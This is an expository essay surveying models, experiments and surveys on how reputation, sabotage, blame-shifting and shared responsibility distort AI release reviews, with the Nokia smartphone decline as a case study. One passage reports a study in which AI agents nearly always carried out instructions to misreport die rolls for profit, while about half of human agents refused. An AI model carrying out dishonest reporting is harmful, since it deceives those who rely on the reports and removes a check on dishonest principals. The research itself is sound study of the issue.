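Concern for reputation can also lead people to defy their superiors. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu consider an employee who alone knows how accurate his information is. He may disobey an instruction to appear competent. So a reviewer who often defies the chief executive is not necessarily more independent than one who agrees.

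### The united front

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005) studies a committee whose members all speak at the same time and then all vote at the same time, so nobody can copy anyone else. It finds that concern for reputation still affects both what the committee decides and what it tells the public.

In the simplest version, two members consider a project that is worth doing only if both have favourable information about it. A competent member always reads the evidence correctly, an incompetent one guesses, and neither knows which he is. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right. Suppose each member has an even chance of being competent. By Visser and Swank's formulas, outsiders will raise their estimate of that chance to 0.60 if the committee goes ahead, because going ahead suggests that the members agreed. They will lower it to 0.45 if the committee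 turns the project down, because the members may have disagreed. If outsiders knew that the members had disagreed, they would put it at 0.33, because two competent members never disagree.

Once a committee has decided, even a member who lost the argument gains by hiding the disagreement. Visser and Swank quote a former vice-chairman of the committee that sets American interest rates, who thought its members should argue in meetings but "close ranks in public". Dissents made up 8% of the votes on that committee's policy directives from 1966 to 1996.

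The wish to look competent can also change the decision. Two members with conflicting information should reject the project, but going ahead would raise each one's reputation by about 0.15. If they value that enough, they will sometimes go ahead despite the expected loss. Outsiders take this into account, which reduces the gain in reputation, so the committee goes ahead in fewer than half of the cases where its members' information conflicts.

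Members who care most about their reputations have the strongest reason to exaggerate a project's merits. Visser and Swank give the example of the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The CIA officials who had developed the plan overstated its chances to President Kennedy's advisers. Several advisers had serious doubts. One of them, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, later admitted that he had hesitated to voice his for fear of seeming presumptuous.

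In this model, reviewers who care about their reputations lean toward whichever choice requires them both to agree, because that outcome shows that they agreed. They lean toward launching if the company launches only when both approve, and toward stopping if it launches unless both object.

In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) tested the theory in a laboratory. Pairs of subjects acted as committees, and other subjects rated them. As predicted, evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that went ahead. Committees could therefore gain from looking united, but they exploited this less than the theory predicts. Those whose pay depended on the ratings went ahead despite conflicting information no more often than those whose pay did not.

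*Decision making in committees* (Levy, 2007) compares committees that publish individual votes with those that keep them secret. When outsiders see only the group's decision, they judge every member by it, and members lean towards the choice that the voting rule already favours. For example, members vote against a reform more often when it needs a supermajority, which makes it even harder to pass. Publishing the votes removes this effect. By analogy, a review body that needs five votes out of six to approve a launch, and keeps the votes secret, may block more launches than the people who wrote the rule intended. Visser and Swank's reasoning suggests the opposite for the same body, since a launch would signal that its members agreed. In their model, members pool what they know before voting, so which prediction is better may depend on how openly the body deliberates.

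Levy found that keeping votes secret, combined with the right voting rule, can produce better decisions than publishing them. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Visser, Swank and Swank (2007) predicted that committees forced to publish transcripts would move their real discussion to private pre-meetings, and found suggestive evidence of this at the US Federal Reserve.

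### What three signatures are worth

Companies often respond to a risky decision by asking more people to approve it. How much protection this gives depends on how the reviewers' mistakes combine, a problem that Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied for organisations that sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give a general formula. If n reviewers each independently approve a project with probability a, and it needs at least k approvals, then:

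chance of approval = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. When all n reviewers must approve, the formula reduces to a^n.

Suppose three independent reviewers each catch a fatal flaw with probability 0.6, and all must approve a launch. Each misses the flaw with probability 0.4, so 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of flawed launches pass. If each relies on the others to look carefully and catches the flaw with probability only 0.2, then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, pass. A single careful reviewer would let through only 40%, and it would take thirteen careless reviewers to match three careful ones. If two of the three copy a careful third, 40% pass, the same as with one reviewer. The board sees three signatures whether the reviewers worked independently, relied on each other, or copied.

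Careful review has a price too. If each independent reviewer also raises a false alarm about 10% of sound launches, requiring all three approvals blocks 27% of them. Lowering the number of approvals reduces that cost but lets more flawed launches through:

| Approvals needed from three independent reviewers | Flawed launches that pass | Sound launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6.4% | 27.1% |
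| Any two | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 78.4% | 0.1% |

The bottom row describes a company in which a product team can go from one reviewer to the next until somebody approves its launch. The choice between the other two rows depends on the stakes. If one proposed launch in ten has a fatal flaw, requiring all three approvals is better than requiring two only when a flawed launch does at least 7.6 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A system that could help someone attack a power grid would easily meet that condition, but a new button in a chat window probably wouldn't.

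In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz assume that the way an organisation arranges its reviewers doesn't change the errors they make. Fear of blame undermines that assumption, because when more reviewers sign off, each takes less of the blame for a missed flaw and so has less to lose by skimming the file.

The order of review matters for the same reason. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a chain of reviewers, each of whom sees only the projects the previous one approved, accepts the same projects as a committee that must be unanimous. The chain can take much less of the reviewers' time, because senior people don't review projects that a junior reviewer has already rejected. But every reviewer after the first knows that someone has already approved the project, and in Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second manager ignores his own information in that situation.

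### Paying people to disagree

A company might avoid some of these problems by giving people a reason to disagree. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed that two opposed advocates can find more information than one neutral investigator, even if each advocate cares only about winning.

It is hard to design a reward for a neutral investigator. Suppose the company can launch a model fully, release it only to vetted customers, or cancel it. The limited release is best if the investigator finds evidence for both a full launch and cancellation, or for neither. The company can't observe how hard he searches, so it can only tie a bonus to the decision. If it pays him for a limited release, he can earn the bonus by finding nothing. If it pays him for a full launch or a cancellation, he has no reason to keep looking once he finds evidence for one, because evidence for the other would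 cost him the bonus.

Suppose a search for evidence on either side of a launch decision costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and a neutral investigator earns a bonus only if exactly one kind of evidence turns up. He earns it half the time whether he searches one side or both, so the second search costs him 1 and gains him nothing, however large the bonus. Suppose instead that the product head earns a bonus only for a full launch and the safety head only for a cancellation. If both search, each earns the bonus a quarter of the time, so any bonus above 4 makes searching worthwhile, and the company hears the evidence on both sides. If searches succeed less often, a large enough bonus can get the neutral investigator to search both sides, but it costs more than paying two advocates.

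In that example, people are paid for the decision. *Partisan Advocates* also analyzes contracts that pay for the information itself, and again finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

The best argument for allowing rivalry into a release decision is that someone who wants a launch stopped will look for flaws that nobody else has a reason to find. This holds only if he gains by revealing a flaw before the launch. The rival in the previous section had a reason to keep quiet, because he could inherit the leader's job after a public failure.

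The company must also be able to check the evidence, because advocates will exaggerate if they can and hide whatever hurts their case. Each side therefore needs enough access to the model, and enough staff and computing power, to find what the other is hiding. Neither side should control anything the other needs, or the research head could win the argument by keeping the other side's engineer busy.

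The company must also keep its promise to pay for either result. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that Dewatripont and Tirole allow the decision-maker to commit to payments based on the outcome. A chief executive who has already announced the launch to investors may be unable to credibly promise to reward whoever gets it cancelled. If he has also made up his mind, the advocate for cancellation can't win, so no bonus for winning will make her search worthwhile.

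The advocates must not make the decision themselves. A safety head who held a veto and earned a bonus for every cancellation could collect the bonus without finding any evidence.

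## What experiments show about sabotage, shifted blame and dissent

People who sabotage colleagues hide it, so researchers can seldom get company data on it, as Riedl, Grad and Lettl note in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*. Economists have therefore set up small contests in laboratories, where they can record every act of sabotage and change one rule at a time. They have also run experiments on whom people blame for a delegated decision and how people behave when they share responsibility for harm. These experiments test whether, and how strongly, people respond to the incentives in the formal models, though none of them involve AI releases.

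### Judging a rival's work

In the experiment that most resembles a release review, reported in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students worked in groups of eight for half an hour. Each student completed form letters, addressed the envelopes by hand and put the finished letters in a box. Each student then counted the envelopes in the other seven boxes and rated the quality of one envelope from each. A supervisor did the same. A letter carrier with no stake in the result also counted and rated all the envelopes, which gave the researchers a neutral standard for judging the students' reports.

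Some students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others competed in a tournament that paid the same rate plus a $25 bonus for the best producer. In one version, only the supervisor's judgement affected pay. In the other, the rivals' judgements also counted, so a student could improve his chance of the bonus by marking the others down.

| Average per student | Envelopes produced | Letter carrier's count, adjusted for quality | Rivals' count, adjusted for quality |
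|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, only the supervisor's judgement counts | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, rivals' judgements count too | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus raised output when only the supervisor's judgement counted, but when rivals' judgements also counted, output fell below its level under piece-rate pay. The published version, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), also concludes that tournaments increase effort only when there is no office politics.

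Most of the damage came from students doing less work. Only 60% of those whose rivals could affect their pay expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% of all participants. When Carpenter and colleagues controlled for this expectation, the fall in output disappeared, so they concluded that students worked less because they expected unfair treatment. However, the students reported their expectations after judging one another, and some may have assumed that others had behaved as they had themselves. If the conclusion is right, a product team that expects a hostile review might put less work into its safeguards and so produce a model that warrants a bad review.

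The sabotage was fairly restrained. A student who cared only about money would have reported that every rival produced nothing, but only nine of about 280 reports did so. Students mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had, typically reporting a lead of four envelopes as three. They were less restrained with the quality ratings, marking down even rivals who had produced the same amount. Judging whether an AI system is ready for release is more like rating quality than counting, so a reviewer could understate a rival's work without telling an obvious lie.

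Rivals also marked each other down by about one envelope when they gained nothing by it, although this result is only weakly significant. Competition alone may therefore make people harsher judges. If so, a fixed salary wouldn't make reviewers fair to a colleague they were competing with for promotion.

Outside the laboratory, Riedl and colleagues studied a crowdsourcing community whose members rate each other's ideas. Members compete in some weeks and rate as neutral outsiders in others, so the researchers could compare their judgements with and without a stake.

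### Larger prizes and more sabotage

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested Lazear's prediction that a bigger gap between winning and losing produces more effort and more sabotage. They recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, one student acted as the employer and set the pay of the other three, either paying them all the same or giving a larger prize to whoever produced the most. The workers then chose how much to spend on effort, which raised their own output, and on sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Luck also affected the results.

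For every 100 points added to the gap, effort rose by 11 and sabotage by 4, compared with the 29 and 8 that the theory predicted. People responded in the direction Lazear expected, but at half the predicted strength or less. They also committed some sabotage when everyone earned the same, which a purely self-interested worker would never do.

The employers seem to have recognised the danger. When the researchers made sabotage impossible, employers chose unequal pay about 85% of the time, compared with 59% when workers could sabotage each other.

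In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, a larger pay gap still raised total output slightly, whereas the bonus in the envelope experiment lowered it when rivals acted as judges. This is probably because the researchers compared different things. Workers on equal pay in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment earned nothing extra for effort, so a contest gave them a reason to work. The students stuffing envelopes already earned a dollar for each one. A low quality rating also reduced what they earned from every envelope, which made further work less worthwhile. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, sabotage reduced the victim's output by the same amount however hard he worked.

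Harbring and Irlenbusch also tried two ways of reducing sabotage, one of which was to change the wording of the instructions. In the basic version, the instructions used neutral language and workers chose two numbers. When the instructions instead spoke of employers, employees and "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The effect was weakest in rounds with unequal pay, where sabotage was higher. It fell only from 11.0 to 9.9 in those rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

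Letting everyone in the group exchange messages had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4 and output more than doubled, largely because groups agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work. But by the last round, messages no longer had a clear effect on effort or sabotage, which suggests that people had cooperated because they expected to keep working together.

### Letting someone else decide

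Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied whether people can escape blame for an unfair decision by having someone else make it. Students in Zurich divided 20 points in groups of four: a decider, a possible delegate and two recipients. A fair split gave everyone 5 points. An unfair split gave the decider and the delegate 9 each and the recipients 1 each. The decider could choose either split or leave the choice to the delegate. One recipient could then give up a point to deduct up to 7 points from the others.

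In the main version, 144 students each played once. In one variation, the decider could delegate to a die roll with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. In another, he could delegate or choose the fair split, but not the unfair one. The table shows the average number of points recipients took after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
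|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The delegate, when the decider could not | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating removed more than two-thirds of the decider's punishment, even though the recipients knew that he could have guaranteed a fair split. Deciders evidently expected this, since only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when a recipient could. In a version with ten rounds, deciders delegated more often as they gained experience, and the recipients did not come to blame them more.

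The last row of the table most resembles a release decision. A chief executive who doesn't want to approve a risky launch himself can leave the decision to a product head who probably will. In that version 64% of delegates chose the unfair split, and recipients still put most of the blame on the delegates. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011) in which people received less punishment for acting through an intermediary, even when they left the intermediary no choice. A review body that can only agree with the chief executive might therefore still protect him from blame.

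The deciders in Zurich couldn't choose their delegates, threaten them or set their pay. A board that saw a chief executive appoint a compliant reviewer might blame him more than these recipients blamed the deciders. In survey experiments by Miller and Reeves, elected executives kept more support by accepting blame than by deflecting it, which also seems to conflict with the Zurich result. Timing may explain the difference. Those executives were responding to a crisis that had already happened, while the deciders in Zurich delegated the choice before any harm occurred. An executive may gain by delegating a decision in advance but lose by blaming the delegate afterwards.

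### One approval among eight

Sharing a decision can also weaken a person's sense that their own choice matters. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered €10 to each of 252 people, mostly undergraduates, if they agreed to let the experimenters gas healthy mice. The laboratory would have killed all the mice anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% agreed. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without knowing what the others had chosen, and if even one person agreed, all eight of the group's mice died. Of the people in these groups, 58.6% agreed.

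All the mice died in every group, mostly because under the rule they survived only if all eight people refused. Even if people in groups had agreed no more often than people deciding alone, the chance of all eight refusing would have been only 0.54^8, or less than 1%. People in groups agreed 12.6 percentage points more often than people deciding alone.

Participants also estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused, in which case their own refusal would save the mice. People who gave low estimates were more likely to take the money. They gave these estimates after deciding, so some may have lowered them to excuse their choice. Falk and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, where people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Observers with no stake in the choice gave estimates similar to the participants' on average,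 which suggests that excuses weren't the main reason for the low estimates.

The charity experiment produced nearly the same result as the first one. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When participants repeated the choice, the share rose to 70.8% in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money and destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money too.

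These findings apply best to a release process in which one willing approver is enough, and less well to a committee that must be unanimous, because any member can stop the launch by refusing. A member who expects all her colleagues to approve knows that the decision depends on her. But if the committee only advises the chief executive, as in the imagined company, she can tell herself that he will launch regardless of her advice. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who said the company would have found someone else if he had refused to take part in its fraud, but added that this didn't excuse him.

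About 18% of participants who were certain their refusal couldn't save the mice still turned down the money. A company could reasonably want such people on a review body, although an experiment with €10 at stake can't show whether they would still refuse if their jobs were at risk.

### Asking for a result without saying how

A person who would not order something dishonest may still set a goal that encourages it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people in the United States to report ten private die rolls, for one cent per spot. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a software agent to do it for them.

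Of the people who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest of those who had to specify exactly what the agent should report for each number, about 50% of those who trained the agent by choosing a set of example reports, and only about 15% of those who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure partly reflects a strict definition of honesty, since the dial had seven settings and only the one for maximum accuracy counted as honest. Someone who chose a middle setting might have seen it as a compromise rather than a request to lie. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead. They also got similar results in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate.

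Nobody in these studies faced punishment for cheating, so people were probably protecting their self-image. By analogy, an executive who tells his staff to get a model through review by June never has to ask anyone to skip a test. He may not even admit to himself that his deadline makes skipped tests more likely.

Human staff may refuse dishonest instructions, however. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. They didn't clearly ask for more cheating from one than from the other. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, about half of the human agents refused, although they would have earned more by complying. The AI models nearly always complied. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced compliance the most.

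The models in that study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well out of date, and current models may respond differently. The human agents' behaviour matters more for release decisions because it suggests that subordinates can act as a check on dishonest instructions. A company that has AI agents run its safety tests could lose that check. But the human agents risked only a small payment by refusing, and an employee might risk much more.

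### Answering for the process or the outcome

One response to these problems is to make people answer for either the outcomes of their decisions or the process they followed. A safety head who has to answer for outcomes will be in trouble if a model she approved does harm. If she has to answer for the process, she must show that she ordered the right tests and took the results seriously, whatever happened afterwards. In principle, answering for the process gives her less reason to block a good launch out of fear, or to defend a bad one because she has already approved it.

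In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to stop people from putting more money into failing projects. Judging people by how they made the decision instead of by its result was one of the most effective. Making failure less threatening also worked well, as did setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it.

The evidence for process accountability has since weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but didn't find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, and the catalogue records the replication as failed. Research on escalation of commitment itself has replicated somewhat better.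 *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's well-known 1976 study of how personal responsibility affects commitment to a failing course of action.

The failed replication concerned accountability, so it doesn't count against setting targets in advance. A safety framework most resembles this remedy because it is written before the tests.

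Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, offers one reason why experiments on accountability might produce conflicting results. It concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically only when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed its own view. People tend to move towards the audience's position if they know it, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

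A typical release meeting would fail several of these tests. The reviewers may have known for months that the chief executive wants to launch, and some may already have approved earlier versions. Asking them to justify their decisions then could produce better justifications without improving the decisions. A company would do better to tell reviewers at the start that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose opinion they don't know.

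### Sincere and appointed dissenters

Companies can also appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the proposal whatever they believe. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with ordinary expert advice. However, *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who sincerely disagreed with the group stimulated more and better ideas than a person assigned to argue against it.

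These results are compatible. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with unchallenged advice, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a real opponent, so an appointed critic can be better than none but worse than a sincere one. The tasks also differed, and an advocate might expose a weak assumption in a plan without inspiring many new ideas. Schwenk had also suggested that devil's advocacy would make people less likely to keep supporting failing projects, but experiments gave this only marginal support.

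Sincere dissent probably works better than assigned dissent because colleagues can't dismiss it as a performance, so a company can't get the same effect by appointing a critic. It can look for employees who already doubt that the model is safe and let them make their case, but this exposes them to retaliation. An appointed critic has some protection because everyone knows he was told to object. Experiments that measure only the quality of a discussion don't account for that advantage.

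Nemeth and colleagues could arrange for the dissenter to be sincere, but a company may be unable to tell a sincere dissenter from a rival who wants the launch to fail. Such a rival may be less honest than an appointed critic but still more persuasive.

### From an hour's task to a career

The experiments on sabotage, delegation and shared responsibility used students or members of the public, not executives or software teams. The participants were mostly strangers competing for small sums, and they could leave after an hour or two without seeing each other again, whereas executives may compete for years for a job worth millions of dollars. The experiments therefore can't show how often executives sabotage each other or shift blame, and the results could either overstate or understate the problem.

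Executives differ from people in experiments in some ways that should make them behave better. They know one another, can retaliate and could lose their jobs if caught. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, people who could communicate sabotaged each other much less while they still expected to work together. But the losers of a contest to become chief executive often leave. Candidates may therefore show the least restraint in the months before the board chooses, when they have little time left to work together.

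Experience could make matters worse. Participants delegated unfair decisions more often as they repeated the task, and people in groups became more willing to keep money from a charity. Executives have had whole careers to learn what their colleagues will blame them for. They may also be unusual, since companies have already selected them for doing well in contests for promotion.

The biggest difference between these experiments and AI release decisions may be how clearly people can see the harm. Participants knew which split was unfair and that the mice would die. An executive deciding on a release has incomplete test results and colleagues who honestly disagree about them, so he can far more easily convince himself that the choice that helps his career is also the right one. Researchers could detect unfair judgements in the envelope experiment because a letter carrier recounted everyone's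 work, but an AI company usually has no equally simple way to establish whether a model was safe enough to release.

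## What managers and AI ethics staff report in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can include people those experiments could not, such as managers who have competed with the same colleagues for years. Their answers can show how common they believe sabotage and self-protection are, and how they think these work. The answers can't show whether either changed a particular release, because a manager who believes a colleague made his project fail doesn't know what would have happened otherwise.

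### Managers who hold back their best people

Zaman and Lakhani (2024) surveyed 335 corporate executives about "top-down sabotage", in which managers deliberately undermine talented subordinates. Harvard's D^3 Institute reports in *Understanding and Addressing Managerial Sabotage in Organizations* that about 30% of the executives had seen it in their present organisation, and over 70% at some point in their careers. About 28% said they had been victims of it in their present organisation, and 60% at some point in their careers. Dubach's *Your Manager Is Not the Problem* and the trade publication People Matters add that 5% of the executives admitted doing it to their own subordinates.

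Most of these percentages measure how many people witnessed or suffered sabotage, not how many committed it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 6% of managers sabotage somebody and that an executive closely observes 20 managers over a career. The chance of seeing at least one saboteur is then 1 − 0.94^20, or 71%. Most executives could therefore have seen sabotage even if few managers commit it.

Almost as many executives said they had been sabotaged in their present organisation as said they had seen sabotage there. If the victims counted themselves as witnesses, almost all the witnesses were also victims. Saboteurs may hide it so well that only the target notices. But people who miss a promotion may also look for someone to blame, and executives with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the survey.

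When asked about the causes, about 21% of respondents named status concerns, roughly as many named both status and money, and only 3.3% named money alone. If they are right, Lazear's remedy of narrowing pay differences would leave much of the problem in place. But most of them were guessing at other people's motives, the subject on which the executives interviewed by Eisenhardt and Bourgeois most often contradicted each other.

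Reported sabotage was also more common where managers had more discretion. Among firms that judged employees against one another, the incidence of sabotage was 46.8% where a manager's subjective judgement decided pay or promotion, and 26.9% where it did not. Discretion may well give employees more opportunity for sabotage. But the firms probably differed in other ways, and an executive who thinks his boss cheated him is more likely to call the firm's evaluations subjective.

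Experiments partly support the idea that managers fear strong subordinates. In one that Dubach describes, 90% of participants chose the more talented partner for a task when their pay depended on absolute performance, but only 60% did when it depended on outperforming that partner. *Top-Down Sabotage in Organizations* (Zaman, 2022) found that managers in an experiment blocked the promotion of productive subordinates to avoid competing with them later. Requiring managers to justify their choice significantly reduced this sabotage when the candidates differed greatly in ability. When the candidates were similar, sabotage was hard to detect even with monitoring. Release decisions are often more like choices between similar candidates, because a reviewer can plausibly justify either decision when the test results are ambiguous.

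Zaman's research covers sabotage that damages a person's chances of being hired or promoted. Blocking a subordinate's launch would be one way to do that, but the survey figures don't show how often managers choose it. *Knowledge sabotage as an extreme form of counterproductive knowledge behavior* (2019) instead covers employees who give a colleague wrong information, or conceal critical information, when they know the colleague needs it. This kind of sabotage is the most likely to distort a release decision. A 2020 paper with the same main title reports that over half of employees had been targets at least once. *Managers' and Senior Executives' Perceptions of Frequency and Type* (Hafer and Gresham, 2012), a pilot survey on "information sabotage", found that one in five managers and senior executives reported having been a victim. The definitions and samples in these studies differ too much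 for any single figure to serve as the rate of sabotage at work.

Some people who obstruct a colleague may not think of it as sabotage. Charness and Levine (2004), in *Sabotage! Survey Evidence on When it is Acceptable*, found that people consider retaliation at work more acceptable when it involves failing to act. A research head who quietly keeps a useful engineer busy elsewhere might truthfully say in a survey that she has never sabotaged anyone.

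### Marking down the closest rival

Ratings that competitors give each other avoid this problem because they record what people did. Riedl and colleagues analysed 38 million such ratings from Threadless, an online community where members submit T-shirt designs and vote on one another's. The data covered ten years, about 75,000 members and more than 150,000 designs.

In a simple model of selfish rating, ratings run from 0 to 1, a strong design deserves 0.8, and a weak one deserves 0.3. Giving a competitor's design 0 lowers its rating by 0.8 if it is strong but only 0.3 if it is weak, so selfish raters would target strong competitors. Giving one's own design 1 raises its rating by 0.7 if it is weak but only 0.2 if it is strong, so competitors with weak designs gain more from promoting themselves.

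The members largely behaved this way. Less skilled members promoted their own designs and did not sabotage others. As members became more skilled, they shifted towards marking down their closest competitors. Riedl and colleagues used two natural experiments, a change in the rating rules and a change in the incentives, to rule out other explanations, such as skilled designers having harsher taste.

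Skilled members were also lenient towards people who did not threaten their chances of winning. Riedl and colleagues suggest that this leniency helps raters justify their harshness towards rivals. A reviewer who is generous to most projects may therefore still be unfair to the one run by her main competitor for promotion.

Ratings on Threadless were anonymous, and each was one of many. A named reviewer at an AI company risks her reputation if she is unfair, but she also has more to gain because her opinion carries far more weight. Unfair reviews might also affect their targets differently. Less skilled Threadless members whom others had marked down were less likely to enter again, while skilled members were more likely to, but an employee whose launch is blocked may have no similar chance to try again.

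### Choosing second best to stay safe

The best survey evidence on blame avoidance comes from a large German public administration. In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers there how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Managers decide defensively when they pass over the option they think best for the organisation and choose one that protects themselves. The average answer was 2.5. Four-fifths reported at least one defensive decision, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

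Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative. Each manager was asked to forward the invitation to subordinates, down through six levels of hierarchy, and managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have done so. People also tend to under-report conduct they are not proud of.

However, the wording of the question encouraged managers to report more defensive decisions. It began by telling them that decisions in organisations are "frequently" defensive, which made such decisions easier to admit and perhaps made managers feel they were expected to admit them. It then asked about decisions with a "defensive component", so managers could truthfully count decisions they would have made anyway. Of the managers, 386 gave an example, and two independent readers judged 88 of these examples unrelated to defensive decisions. Some of the remaining examples also fit the definition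 poorly. One manager kept a bad IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another, which sounds more like inertia than self-protection.

In one example, a manager gave a job to an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, despite being fairly confident that an outside candidate would do it better. In another, a manager kept a senior colleague who was harming the team, to avoid a confrontation, and part of the team's services stalled for 16 months. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and giving in to superiors for 19%. If reviewers at AI companies behave similarly, many bad approvals would come from a desire to avoid an unpleasant meeting rather than from concern about lawsuits or promotion.

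Artinger and colleagues also describe managers who hire consultants after deciding, so that they will have someone to blame if things go wrong. The chief executive in the imagined company does much the same by filing a consultancy's reassuring letter.

In a survey that Artinger and colleagues cite, 93% of American doctors reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans. Defensive choices can also be reckless. For example, an investment manager may follow everyone else in buying an asset he privately thinks is overpriced.

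Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for causes rather than culprits. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and all the factors Artinger and colleagues measured explained only about 13% of the variation between them. Seniority made no clear difference. A survey can't show what causes what, but a later scenario experiment with 315 managers offers some evidence. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) found that managers made more defensive decisions only when people felt unsafe speaking up and their leader also seemed inauthentic.

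Managers' explanations for their defensive decisions were less reliable than the examples they gave. Many blamed political interference, but managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the others. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some respondents were using politicians as scapegoats, even though the survey was anonymous.

### Bad news at Nokia

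At the end of 2007, Nokia made half the smartphones sold worldwide. Three years later it was losing the market to Apple and Android phones. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2015) uses 76 interviews with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts, to examine why the company failed to produce a phone to match the iPhone.

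Nokia's leaders knew about the threat from the iPhone. They had good specifications for it about a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised the lack of touch screens at every executive meeting. Because they feared competitors and shareholders, they put their staff under great time pressure, but they did not reveal how serious the danger was. One top manager knew that Symbian, Nokia's main operating system, needed replacing, but felt unable to admit it publicly because that might have hurt sales and destroyed morale.

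Middle managers were more afraid of the people above them. Interviewees described a chairman who shouted at people in front of their colleagues, and an executive who pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Frequent reorganisations forced staff to reapply for their jobs. One manager suggested criticising a top manager's decision, and recalled a colleague replying that he didn't have the courage because he had a family and small children.

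According to Vuori and Huy, middle managers responded by hiding poor results from usability tests, preparing demonstrations that exaggerated progress, and waiting for someone else to mention problems first. Top managers made this worse by favouring newcomers who promised more. The top team had no software engineers, which made it harder for them to recognise that the reports were too optimistic, and one executive thought a touch-screen phone was almost ready when it was far behind schedule. The definition of internal politics used here covers a manager who hid test results to keep his job, but not the several who sincerely but wrongly thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked fast 3G data.

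Rivalry between departments at Nokia did not expose the problems either. A software vice-president said nobody criticised another unit in front of the chief executive, because its managers would retaliate at the first opportunity. Expecting to work together again reduced sabotage in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, but at Nokia it seems to have suppressed honest criticism. If members of a release committee never criticise each other's projects, they may also be avoiding retaliation.

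Most of the interviews took place between late 2012 and early 2014, when Nokia's decline was common knowledge and people who had worked on its failed products had reason to blame frightening bosses. To guard against this bias, Vuori and Huy separately asked people at different levels about the same events, pressed for specific incidents instead of general impressions, and checked the answers against documents. Some of the documents predate the collapse, including a 2007 news article about fear among Nokia's employees and personal notes that two employees wrote between 2005 and 2007.

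Vuori and Huy also showed their explanation to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people easily agree with a plausible story that blames the company's culture. They also sent a summary to 331 more of Nokia's former managers and especially invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of them confirmed the main findings. The silence of the rest is hard to interpret.

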